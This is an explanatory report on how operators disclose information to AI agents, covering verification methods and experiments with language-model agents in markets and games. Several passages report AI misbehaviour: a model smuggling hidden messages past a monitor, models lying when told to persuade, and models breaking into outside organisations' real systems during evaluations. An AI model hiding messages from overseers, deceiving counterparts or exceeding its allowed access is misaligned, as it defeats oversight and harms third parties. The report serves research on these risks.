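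With one agent, welfare is that agent's payoff, so the operator can tell it everything and the agent can believe it. The recommendations for the two servers and the policy that informs half the agents in the three-road game also reach the first-best, so the operator has no reason to depart from them. The same is true of the opt-in policy in the four-road game, although there the agents must commit to following the recommendations.

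The agents must still expect the messages to be informative. As Kamenica and Lin note, every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages. In the three-road game, agents that ignored the messages would all take the safe road, and the average trip would take 60 minutes instead of 45.

They must also be right about the operator's goal. In the earlier example with a bonus of $\lambda$ for each act of cooperation, an operator with $\lambda$ below 1 wants what the agent wants and can tell the truth. An operator with $\lambda$ above 1 would call every counterparty reliable, so the agent would ignore it and lose the whole benefit of the information. A small bias does no harm here because the agent has only two actions. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) finds that in its model even a small desire to persuade can cause a large loss of welfare if the sender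 cannot commit.

When a policy falls short of the first-best, even an operator that cares only about welfare may want to lie. Suppose each agent in a large group can run its job on its own server, which takes 100 minutes, or on a shared one. On good days the shared server takes $100x$ minutes if a fraction $x$ of the agents use it. On bad days it takes 104 minutes, however many use it. Good and bad days are equally likely, and only the operator knows which kind of day it is.

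Under full disclosure, everyone uses the shared server on good days and nobody does on bad days, so jobs always take 100 minutes. In the first-best, half the agents use it on good days, which cuts the average to 75 minutes on good days and 87.5 overall. But an agent told "own server" would disobey, because the chance of saving 50 minutes on a good day outweighs the risk of losing 4 on a bad one. The best policy that agents will obey sends 80% of them to the shared server on good days. An agent told "own server" then thinks the day is good with probability 1/6. Switching would save it 20 minutes on a good day and lose it 4 on a bad day, so its expected gain is zero. Under this policy, jobs average 84 minutes on good days and 92 overall.

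If the operator cannot commit, it will not keep to sending 80% of the agents to the shared server on a good day. If the agents follow its recommendations, it can cut that day's average from 84 minutes to 75 by sending only half of them there. Agents that expect this ignore the advice to use their own server, so no informative equilibrium exists and the average goes back to 100 minutes.

Checking the truth of messages does not help. On bad days the operator would prove that the day is bad to keep agents off the shared server. Agents that saw no such proof would know the day was good, and all of them would use the server. Counting messages does not help either. Over many days, 40% of the messages should be "shared server". The operator could send that message to 52% of the agents on good days and 28% on bad days, which keeps the total at 40% and lowers the average to about 88 minutes if everyone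 obeys. To detect this, the agents would have to know which days were good and count those separately.

The network with a bridge that Das and colleagues studied has the same problem. The operator made its advice convincing by sending 23% of drivers over the bridge on heavy days. But once a heavy day comes, it would rather send nobody, because that would cut the average trip from 2.09 hours to about 1.88.

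Verification does not change the cap on welfare, because the proof of the cap allows for any messages, honest or not, but it can affect how much of the cap the operator reaches. In the shared-server example, the averaged cap is 100/87.5, or about 1.14. The gain factor is 100/92, or about 1.09, if the agents can check that the operator follows its policy, and 1 (no gain) if they cannot. In the three-road game, the operator reaches the whole cap of 4/3 without any checks, provided that the agents trust its goal and keep their messages private.

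### When agents compare messages

In that game, which Nachbar and Xu constructed, only half of the agents know which of two risky roads is good, and the others take the safe road. If the agents compare messages, everyone learns which road is good. They all take it, because it is quicker than the safe road until everybody is on it, and the average travel time rises from 45 minutes back to an hour. If only half of the uninformed agents find out, the average is about 49 minutes.

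An uninformed agent would want the others to share what they know, since its trip takes 60 minutes and the good road takes 30. The informed agents as a group would rather keep the secret, because every newcomer slows them down. But in a large crowd, an informed agent loses almost nothing by telling one other, so even a small favour in return would make it worthwhile.

Informed agents are still tempted to share their information when there are only ten agents. The travel time on the good road is then 6 minutes multiplied by the number of agents on it, so five informed agents take 30 minutes each. If one of them informs a sixth agent, all six take 36 minutes each. The sixth agent saves 24 minutes and its informant loses 6, so both can gain if the sixth agent compensates the informant. The other four informed agents together lose 24 minutes, and the total for all ten agents rises from 450 minutes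 to 456. To prevent such deals, an operator must stop the agents from communicating or make sure they have nothing to offer each other.

Some private policies need no such protection. In the two-server example, an agent that hears "left" already knows that the other has heard "right", so comparing messages reveals nothing new. In the robbers' game, the lock-picker knows which safe is full and the explosives expert does not, but each already gets its highest possible payoff, so sharing the secret would help neither. The policy for the seven agents does need protection. When the counterparty is unreliable, the three agents that hear "cooperate" would gain by asking the others what they heard, because a single "refuse" proves that the counterparty is unreliable. The other four would lose nothing by answering.

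Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, measure how much an operator loses by protecting a policy against leaks. In their example, a seller privately advises three buyers, whose payoffs do not depend on each other. If the product is good, the best policy recommends it to all three. If it is bad, the policy always recommends it to a trusting buyer, half the time to a cautious one and once in a thousand times to a sceptic. The seller's average profit from a bad product is then about 0.9. But if the sceptic reveals that it got no recommendation, the others know that the product is bad, and the profit falls to about 0.002.

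The seller can prevent this by sometimes withholding recommendations for good products. It recommends a good product to each buyer with probability one half, and makes each combination of recommendations for a bad product a quarter as likely as before. One leaked message then no longer changes what the others do. The profit from a bad product is about 0.22, but the average profit from a good product drops from about 2.1 to 0.9. On these figures, the protected policy beats full disclosure only if fewer than about 16% of products are good. Haghtalab and colleagues note that full disclosure easily matches the profit in the good state, so a seller can choose the better of the two policies.

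They also prove general bounds on the ratio of the sender's payoff under the best private policy to its payoff under the best policy that withstands any $k$ leaked messages per receiver. If each additional agent that follows a recommendation adds less to the sender's payoff than the one before, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to $k$. If each adds more, the worst-case ratio doubles with every leak until it is on the order of the number of agents. In that case, a number of leaks proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents can be enough to make private messages no better for the sender than public ones.

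Random leaks are less harmful, and a simpler remedy may be enough. If one of the three buyers, chosen at random, broadcasts its message, the seller can stop recommending anything to the sceptic, so that the sceptic's message contains no information. The seller then keeps about two thirds of its original profit from a bad product. Similarly, an operator can identify the agent whose messages would reveal the most to the others and send that agent the same message in every state.

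## How AI agents could check what they are told

An agent can apply Bayes's rule to a message only if it knows the operator's policy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, points out that agents may be unable to know the policy when the sender is itself an advanced AI. They can question such a sender but cannot see how it arrives at its messages.

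An agent built on a language model can be in a worse position, because the operator may write everything the agent reads, including the announcement of the policy. In the cooperation example, the operator could write that it recommends three in seven of the unreliable counterparties and then recommend all of them. It could also write that an auditor has confirmed the policy, or make up the output of any tool the agent uses to check. Cryptography cannot help this agent, because the agent would read the result of any check in text that the operator controls.

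A useful check therefore has to run out of the operator's reach. The customer for whom the agent acts could host the agent, or run a small program that tests each message before the agent sees it. Given such a place to run them, the available methods establish different things:

| Method | Is the message true? | Did the operator follow its policy? | What did the other agents hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
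| Signature on each message | No | No | Yes, if agents show each other their messages |
| Public log of messages | No | Roughly, once the states are known | Yes, if the log contains the full text |
| Hardware that proves which program it runs | No | Yes, if the program receives the true state | Only how the program produces their messages |
| Proof of following a hidden rule | No | Yes, if the rule receives the true state | Only that their messages fit the rule |
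| Disclosure on conditions | Yes, by assumption | Does not apply | No |
| Counting past messages and states | Only how often | Roughly, if the policy never changes | No |

### Signatures, logs and attested hardware

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. The text may still be false, but the operator can't deny having sent it. In an earlier example, the operator tells one agent that the left server is fast and the other that the right one is. By showing both signed messages, the agents can prove to anyone that the operator lied to one of them.

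Signatures also undermine policies that depend on agents keeping their messages private. In the three-road game, an agent that buys a tip about the good road no longer has to trust the seller, because the tip carries the operator's signature. Monitoring the agents' conversations may not prevent such deals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

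An operator could also record a fingerprint of every message in a public log that it can add to but not alter. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the message, and changing the message would give a different number. Logging the full text instead would turn every private policy into a public one. The operator has to add random characters to each message before computing its fingerprint, because an agent could otherwise compute the fingerprints of "left" and "right" and see which one the operator logged for its neighbour. An auditor who later receives the messages can check them against the fingerprints and count how many unreliable counterparties the operator recommended.

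The log doesn't record what the operator sends by another route. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* studies a similar problem, in which a sender can run private tests in addition to its public one. No equilibrium gives the sender its full commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and if the sender could gain from selecting results after its best public test. An operator that honours its public policy may therefore still fall short of that payoff if agents suspect the policy also has a private part.

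Some processors can prove which program they are running, a process called attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. Customers can compare the fingerprint with that of the published code. Attestation could supply the commitment the theory assumes. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025), in *Signaling with Commitment*, list algorithms, AI and smart contracts as possible sources of commitment, alongside institutions, contracts and reputation.

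If the sender is a short program, attestation reveals its policy almost completely, because anyone can read in the code that it recommends each unreliable counterparty with probability 3/7. If the sender is a language model, attestation shows which model and instructions produced the messages, but nobody can read the probabilities off the model's weights. Customers with access to a copy of the model could estimate them by running it repeatedly. A thousand runs on unreliable counterparties would usually give the recommendation rate to within about three percentage points, unless the model can distinguish test cases from real ones.

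Attestation depends on the manufacturer and on nobody extracting the key from the chip. It also doesn't check the program's input, so an operator that enters "reliable" for every counterparty will get a recommendation every time, even if the program works exactly as published. To prevent this, the program would have to take its facts from someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a payment company that signs each counterparty's record.

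### Proving that a hidden rule has stated properties

Publishing the code can reveal more than the operator wants, such as its costs or its real aims. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how an operator can bind itself to a rule without ever revealing it. The operator first publishes a sealed version of the rule and a proof that the rule has certain properties, such as that no participant gains by lying. After the participants report their types, the operator announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the sealed rule. Both proofs are zero-knowledge, which means they show that a statement is correct and reveal nothing else.

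In the simplest example, the operator seals a price one binary digit at a time. Everyone knows a large prime number $q$ and two other numbers, $g$ and $h$. To seal a 0, the operator picks a secret exponent $\rho$ and publishes the remainder when $g^{\rho}$ is divided by $q$. To seal a 1, it uses $h$ in place of $g$. With $q=23$, $g=2$ and $h=3$, publishing the number 9 does not reveal the digit, because $2^5=32$ and $3^2=9$ both leave a remainder of 9.

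With a prime this small, the operator could find both exponents and later claim whichever digit suited it. If the prime has many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to find the second exponent, so the operator can't change its digit. $g$ and $h$ must be chosen at random, since an operator that chose them could pick a pair whose relation it already knew. Canetti and colleagues say that their pricing and auction examples need little enough computation to run on a smartwatch, and they prove that the approach extends to any rule.

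An earlier version of their paper applies the idea to recommendations. The operator seals a rule that turns random digits into one recommended action per agent, and proves that the rule is obedient. Once the digits are drawn, the operator privately tells each agent its action and proves that the action follows from the rule. Two agents choosing between servers could verify that following the advice is their best choice without seeing the rule.

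If agents can see the random digits, they may be able to infer what the operator is hiding. Suppose the rule recommends cooperating with an unreliable counterparty only when a public draw from 1 to 7 is 3 or less. An agent that knew this, saw a 5 and was told to cooperate would conclude that the counterparty was reliable. Canetti and colleagues note that the operator can prevent this by including a secret reshuffling of the draws in the sealed rule, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes any single draw uninformative.

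Their main results are about mechanisms such as auctions, where the inputs are the participants' reports. In a disclosure policy, the main input is the state, which only the operator sees, so the operator could again use a false input. Having the source sign its facts would solve this problem here too. For example, if a server signs its load report, the operator can prove that its message follows from a validly signed report without showing the report to anyone.

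The proofs cover only properties that someone can state formally. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cannot show whether a rule respects the spirit of a law, or help a participant choose between rival operators that have all proved the same properties. Customers also have to trust the software that checks the proofs, as web users trust the software behind the browser's lock icon.

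Zero-knowledge proofs have an advantage over signatures when a policy depends on secrecy between agents. According to the earlier version of the paper, if an agent takes an active part in the checking, the operator can convince it that its message is genuine without giving it anything that would convince another agent. The tip in the three-road game would then be as hard to sell as an unsigned one.

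### Disclosing facts on conditions

Agents could also show each other verified facts directly, without relying on the operator. But they may refuse if the facts could hurt them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. One has an army that may be weak or strong. If the army is strong, the country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm it. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could then attack. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the other country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two go to war.

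They propose that agents disclose information conditionally. Each agent submits a program that can examine the other agents' programs before it reveals anything. The strong country's program would admit inspectors only if the other country's program ruled out an attack on the weak point. Similarly, suppose that a buyer's agent would pay up to 1,000 dollars and a seller's agent would accept 700. Each program could reveal its agent's limit and trade at the midpoint if the other program does the same, and otherwise reveal nothing and refuse to trade. The agents would then trade at 850 dollars, with no reason to bluff.

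DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure if the others combined against it, sharing their facts with each other but not with that agent. These outcomes include efficient ones that no scheme based on unverified reports can reach, because some agent would lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how to keep the programs from waiting for each other forever.

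All of this assumes that agents can verify the facts and read each other's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that existing systems could not do this. A language model's weights are no easier for another agent to interpret than for a person. Short programs that handle only the disclosure and the trade are more promising, and an operator could run them for the agents on attested hardware.

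### Learning the policy from experience

If agents learn the true state after each round, they can estimate the operator's policy from its record. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) models an operator that keeps to one policy and an agent that counts how often each state has come with each message, then uses these frequencies as its beliefs. This is a stronger check than counting messages alone. The car seller's trick of passing bad cars in place of good ones doesn't change the pass rate, but a buyer that learned which cars were good would notice it.

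A policy designed for agents that know it can do badly with agents that have to learn it. In the cooperation example, the best policy leaves the agent's belief at exactly 0.5, the lowest level at which the agent cooperates. An agent that estimates this belief from a sample will get a figure below 0.5 almost half the time, and then it refuses. After 100 rounds, cooperation is about 32% instead of 60%, hardly more than under full disclosure. A longer record does not help, because the estimate keeps landing on either side of 0.5.

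The operator can do better by recommending fewer unreliable counterparties. If 60% of the counterparties it recommends are reliable, an agent that knows the policy cooperates half the time, and an agent that has learned the policy over 100 rounds cooperates about 47% of the time.

Probine and colleagues prove a general limit on what the operator loses because the agent has to learn. If the operator's payoff lies between 0 and 1, then in round $k$

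$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{p(s)}{k}}\;\frac{\nu_s}{d_s},$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of message $s$, $\nu_s$ measures how uncertain the state remains after that message, and $d_s$ is the distance from the agent's correct belief to the nearest belief at which it would change its action. The bound can be very loose. For the policy that aims at 60%, it allows a loss of 35 percentage points after 100 rounds, when the actual loss is about 3.

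The formula still implies that a policy is easier to learn if it uses few messages, so that each comes up more often, and if each message leaves the agent in little doubt about what to do. Probine and colleagues find policies with these features when they optimise safety alerts for people who have to learn what the alerts mean. Under full disclosure $\nu_s$ is zero, so the agent understands a message fully after seeing it once.

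An operator with a good record can still mislead agents later. It could behave well for 100 rounds and then use the trust it has built up to pass off unreliable counterparties as reliable. An agent's own record also doesn't show what other agents were told.

### How language models use costly checks

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) reports tests of language models in a game where checking is possible but expensive. The sender represents a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or the seller of a used car. It knows 12 or 24 facts about its case, such as how complete a car's service record is, each scored from 0 to 4. It decides which facts to state and what values to claim, pays a fee for each statement, and adds a short covering note.

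The receiver screens the application or claim, or considers buying the car. Its tools can check half of the facts, but some tools are unreliable and each use has a cost. It can make checks up to a limit, which ranges from two to four in the small version of the game and from three to eight in the large one, and then it has to estimate every fact. The sender benefits from an accurate estimate of some facts and a high estimate of others. Both sides know these incentives, how the facts are correlated, and what the checks cost. If a fully reliable check exposes a lie, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion and the receiver gets the maximum score for accuracy.

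Five models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash) played both roles against each other and against themselves, with 90 games per pairing in each version. Mahmud and colleagues scored how far claims were from the truth, weighted by the importance of each fact, but did not report how often senders lied. With 12 facts, GPT-4.1-mini scored zero, so it did not lie, but it left out about half of the facts by weight. The other four lied, and three of them made less accurate claims about facts the receiver could not check. Grok scored 0.20 on checkable facts and 0.38 on the rest, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and 0.21.

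With 24 facts, every sender left out at least half of them by weight. Kimi did well in the small game by lying boldly, but the receivers caught its lies more often in the large game, and Grok overtook it.

For receivers, the published scores are almost exactly accuracy minus the cost of checks. These are the averages with 12 facts:

| Receiver | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
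| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The receivers were about equally accurate, so their ranking depended mainly on how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent more than a perfect estimate would have been worth. With 24 facts, accuracy also varied little, from 0.75 to 0.77, while the cost of checks ranged from 0.20 to 0.74. Grok improved when Mahmud and colleagues added a spending limit and a summary of the most successful receivers' checking habits to its prompt. With 24 facts, it spent about 19% less on checks and its score rose by 6.5%, but with 12 facts its score rose by less than 1%.

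Mahmud and colleagues also varied what the receiver could verify, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and the fee for each statement, Grok lied much more and GPT-5-mini's estimates were least accurate. When GPT-5-mini automatically saw the true value of any fact Grok mentioned, lying largely stopped and its estimates were most accurate. But Grok then left out unfavourable facts, so the full disclosure that the unravelling argument predicts did not happen. The fee for each statement may partly explain this.

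The prompts told senders to persuade, so the results do not show how much these models would mislead without that instruction. Each game also had one receiver and a sender that announced no policy, so the receiver could check only whether statements were true. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers, but five models are weak evidence for that, especially since GPT-5-mini did well in both roles and GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both.

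An operator may also give agents false information by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on tests in which the operator told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models broke into the real systems of three outside organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident, so incidents can go unnoticed even with a complete log. A signature or a proof that the operator had followed its policy would not have helped, because the operator believed what it wrote. The models would have had to test the claim itself. The tests harmed organisations that had no part in them, and a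 price of anarchy calculated from the agents' payoffs would leave out those organisations' losses.

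## What experiments with language-model agents have measured

The price of anarchy describes agents that reach an equilibrium, and language-model agents may not reach one. Two studies from 2026 measured what language-model agents do when they learn more about each other. Erdogan and colleagues varied what agents in a market knew about each other's values and costs. Ilami and Heydari varied which agents could see what others had done in earlier rounds.

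### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, copies of a single model filled all the roles, and the prompt told each copy to maximise its own gain. They compared secrecy and full disclosure with a coarse policy that gave agents less than the exact numbers:

| Market | What the agents do | What coarse disclosure reveals |
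|---|---|---|
| Double auction (30 markets) | Three buyers and three sellers each name one price, once and at the same time | The order of the buyers' values and the order of the sellers' costs |
| Trade (90 markets) | Two agents with stocks of two goods negotiate an exchange in up to eight messages | Which good the other agent values more |
| Bargaining (15 pairs of value and cost) | A buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item in two, four or six messages | That some price would benefit both |

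The double auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

Full disclosure lowered the total gains in these auctions for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when it knew only the rankings and 64.1% when it knew all the values and costs. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model that did better with full disclosure.

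The agents lost these gains by holding out for too good a price. Suppose a buyer values the item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. A buyer that knows the cost may bid 45, and a seller that knows the value may ask for 75. They then fail to trade, although any price between 40 and 80 would have benefited both. With every model, sellers asked for more above their costs under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure. Buyers also bid further below their values with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The ranking of the prices was hardly affected, since each model would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains under either policy if every profitable pair the ranking produced had traded.

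Full disclosure did the most damage in markets where trades were worth the most. When even the least valuable worthwhile trade was worth 35 to 50, full disclosure reduced the number of trades for nine models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5. When that trade was worth only 2 to 8, several models, including GPT-6 Sol, completed more trades with full disclosure.

### The measured cap

As described earlier, an operator that has run its agents under full disclosure can cap the gain from any other policy without assuming an equilibrium. Here this measured cap is the inverse of the share of the possible gains that the agents achieved. These are the caps for some of the models that Erdogan and colleagues tested:

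| Market and model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure | Measured cap | Gain factor of coarse over full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% | 1.10 | 1.08 |
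| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% | 1.27 | None; full disclosure is better by 1.15 |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% | 1.17 | None; full disclosure is better by 1.19 |

In the first five rows, coarse disclosure, which tells agents only the rankings, achieves most of the gain possible under any policy. An operator that runs Grok 4.7 in such auctions could improve on coarse disclosure by at most 3%, so it has little reason to look for a better policy. With Claude Sonnet 5 in trade, full disclosure does better than coarse disclosure, and an untried policy might still add up to 17%.

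A measured cap applies only to the model, prompts and kind of market that produced it. Erdogan and colleagues' confidence intervals reflect differences between markets but not how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same market again, so small differences, such as that between 1.10 and 1.08, mean little.

The price of anarchy gives no finite cap for these auctions. Values and costs lie between 0 and 100, buyers may not bid above their values, and sellers may not ask for less than their costs. Suppose every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks for 101. A buyer cannot raise its bid to 101, because the item is worth at most 100 to it, and a seller cannot profit by lowering its price to 0, because its cost is at least 0. No agent can gain by changing its price alone, so this is an equilibrium in which nobody trades. The total gain is zero, which makes the price of anarchy zero and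 its inverse infinite.

The same auctions also have an equilibrium in which every worthwhile trade takes place. All the agents that should trade name the same market-clearing price, and an agent that holds out for a better one loses its trade. The price of stability is therefore 1, and an operator would have nothing to gain if the agents reached this equilibrium. In theory, the gain factor can be anywhere from 1 to infinity, depending on which equilibrium the agents reach, and only measurement can narrow the range. Trade and bargaining also have equilibria with no agreement, in which each side offers only terms the other won't accept and refuses any others.

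### Exact values help some agents find better trades

In the trading game, each agent holds more of the good that the other values more. Suppose one agent has four apples and one pear, and values an apple at 40 and a pear at 60. The other has one apple and four pears, and values an apple at 90 and a pear at 10. If they swap four apples for four pears, the first agent gains 80 and the second gains 320, for a total of 400. If the first agent gives only one apple for the four pears, it gains 200 and the second gains 50, for a total of 250.

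An agent that knows its partner's exact values can see that the partner would still come out ahead by accepting one apple for four pears, which it couldn't tell from knowing only that the partner prefers apples. Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers of this kind, which raise the proposer's gain but lower both the partner's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent had more room to make them, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 0.63 per negotiation under coarse disclosure and 1.50 under full disclosure. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the possible total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5%.

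Claude Sonnet 5 also made such counteroffers, but exact values helped it find much better trades, and both sides gained. This benefit matters more when the task is harder. With ten goods instead of two, full disclosure beat coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models, and the tenth, GPT-6 Sol, did about equally well with either. GPT-5.1, which had done better with coarse disclosure with two goods, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

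Conversation can replace some disclosure, so an operator whose agents can talk at length has less to gain by telling them about each other. When the agents could exchange twelve messages instead of two, GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points under secrecy but by only 2.8 points under full disclosure.

### When the operator wants balanced deals

In the bargaining game, every agreement creates the same total gain, and the price only divides it. Erdogan and colleagues therefore scored how evenly the agents divided the gain. With value $v$, cost $c$ and price $p$, the score is

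$$\frac{4\,(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2},$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side gets everything or the agents fail to agree.

With six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 reached agreement in 80% of negotiations under coarse disclosure and in all of them under full disclosure, but their average score fell from 0.71 under coarse disclosure to 0.17 under full disclosure. An operator that cares only about welfare cannot improve on full disclosure with these agents, because they always agree under it and the measured cap on the gain factor is exactly 1. For an operator that wants balanced deals, the measured cap is about 6, and coarse disclosure achieves a gain factor of about 4. GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 under coarse disclosure to 0.83 under full disclosure, so neither operator would want to withhold the exact numbers from it.

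The bargaining results also show how closely the agents follow game theory. The agent that starts always makes the last offer, which the other can only accept or refuse. If both sides reason backwards from that offer, the agent that starts gets almost the whole gain, whether the limit is two, four or six messages. GPT-5.1 came close to this prediction with two messages and full disclosure. Its sellers got 97.3% of the gain when they started and 0.4% when they did not. With six messages, they got 74.5% and 32.6%. Most other models also divided the gain more evenly in longer conversations, but Grok 4.7 sellers that started still got 98.7%.

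### Different models, and a mediator

Because agents from different developers will often meet in a real market, Erdogan and colleagues paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 in all six combinations. In auctions, full disclosure lowered every pair's gains, by between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points. Gains fell even in the three pairs that included Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had gained from full disclosure when it dealt only with copies of itself. An operator therefore cannot always predict the results of a mixed market from tests of each model alone.

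In trade, the strongest results for pairs of different models resembled those for single models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, which had each done better with full disclosure, gained between 10.8 and 23.8 points from it when they traded with each other. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini, full disclosure led to a loss of 9.6 points in markets that gave one side more room to extract gains, and made little difference in the others. In bargaining, every pair did better with full disclosure when there was little to divide, because the exact numbers helped the agents find an acceptable price. When there was a lot to divide, the pairs that included GPT-5.1 did worse with full disclosure.

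Another variant gave the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximise the total gain. The mediator proposed one exchange, and each trader privately accepted or refused it. On the same 30 markets, when the traders negotiated directly, the four models tested did better with coarse disclosure than with full disclosure. The mediator did best with full disclosure, which brought the total gain close to the highest possible and achieved almost everything the measured cap allows. With less information, direct negotiation did better than mediation because the traders could learn about each other by talking.

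An operator can use exact values without showing them to the agents that would exploit them. The mediator's proposal works like a recommendation, which each agent follows only if it expects to gain. But this variant also changed the instructions and how the agents communicated, so Erdogan and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to who held the information.

### Seeing what other agents have done

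Ilami and Heydari studied a different kind of disclosure, in which the operator chose which agents could see one another's past actions. It could add as many as 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's history. In each episode, ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played one of six games for 20 rounds. Every agent knew the rules, its own history and a one-line summary of the group's last result. They ran 1,080 episodes, twelve for each condition. The scores below are total welfare over the rounds, with each round counting 5% less than the one before.

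| Game | No links | All 90 links | Better policy and gain factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try an unknown option or take a safe one | 1,823 | 2,031 | All links, 1.11 |
| Choose numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | All links, 1.53 |
| Stag hunt: a high reward only if all ten cooperate | 2,082 | 2,408 | No clear trend |
| Public goods: give tokens to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 | No links, 1.69 |
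| Public goods that pay only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | No links, 1.30 |
| Go to a bar that is unpleasant when crowded | 192 | 125 | No links, 1.54 |

Observation helped when the group benefited from agents learning from each other or converging on a target, and hurt when agents could benefit at the group's expense. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to agents responding to those they can see, and their logs support that explanation. In five games, agents moved towards the actions of the agents they observed, while in the bar game they moved away from those actions. The contributions that spread in the public-goods game were mostly low.

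Adding links did not always lower welfare. In the threshold game, welfare fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and was lowest with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spreads free-riding but can also help a group coordinate to cross the threshold.

The researchers then fixed the number of links at 40 and varied their pattern. In the "barbell", two groups mostly watched their own members and a bridge connected them. It was the worst of the four patterns in all three games where observation hurt, and welfare was 13% to 33% lower than under the best pattern. Each group probably settled into its own bad habits and had too little contact with the other to correct them. In the other games, the pattern made little difference. An operator that divides its agents into teams might create a barbell unintentionally.

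### The public-goods game and its price of anarchy

In each round of the public-goods game, an agent has 20 tokens and can give any number of them to the pool. The pool is multiplied by 5 and divided equally among the ten agents, so a token in the pool returns 0.5 to its giver and 5 to the group. In a single round, an agent that cares only about its own payoff keeps all its tokens, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium leaves each agent with 20, for a total of 200. If all ten agents give all their tokens, each gets 100, for a total of 1,000. The one-round price of anarchy is therefore 0.2, which allows a gain factor of up to 5.

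Over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting less, the first-best total is about 12,830 and the total with no contributions is about 2,566. Without links, the agents contributed about 13 tokens on average and reached 72% of the first-best total. With all links, they contributed about 6 tokens and reached 43%. Starting from all links, the measured cap on the gain is a factor of 2.3, and removing the links achieved a factor of 1.69. The cap is lower than 5 because even the agents with all links contributed far more than the one-round equilibrium predicts.

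In the bar game, by contrast, agents with all 90 links did no better than if they had all stayed at home. They scored 125 over 20 rounds, while ten agents that never went out would score 128. An agent gets 10 at the bar if at most six agents go, −2 if more go, and 1 at home, so the highest total is 64 per round. An agent can always secure 1 by staying at home, so every equilibrium totals at least 10, and an equilibrium in which all agents randomise totals exactly 10. This allows a gain factor of up to 6.4.

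The theorem about full disclosure concerns facts that chance fixes before anyone acts, such as which server is fast. It does not cover these results, because the agents choose their actions while the policy is in force, so the policy changes the past actions that it later discloses. The public-goods game has no hidden state, because every agent knows the rules. A theory of single rounds would therefore predict that the agents contribute nothing under any policy, and that links make no difference.

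Repetition also creates new equilibria. Suppose all agents contribute everything until somebody holds back, and nothing from then on. An agent that keeps its tokens gets 110 instead of 100 in that round, but only 20 in every later one. If the game has no known end and agents discount each round by 5%, contributing is worth 2,000 to an agent and holding back is worth 490. The agents do not need links to sustain this equilibrium, because the group summary includes the size of the pool.

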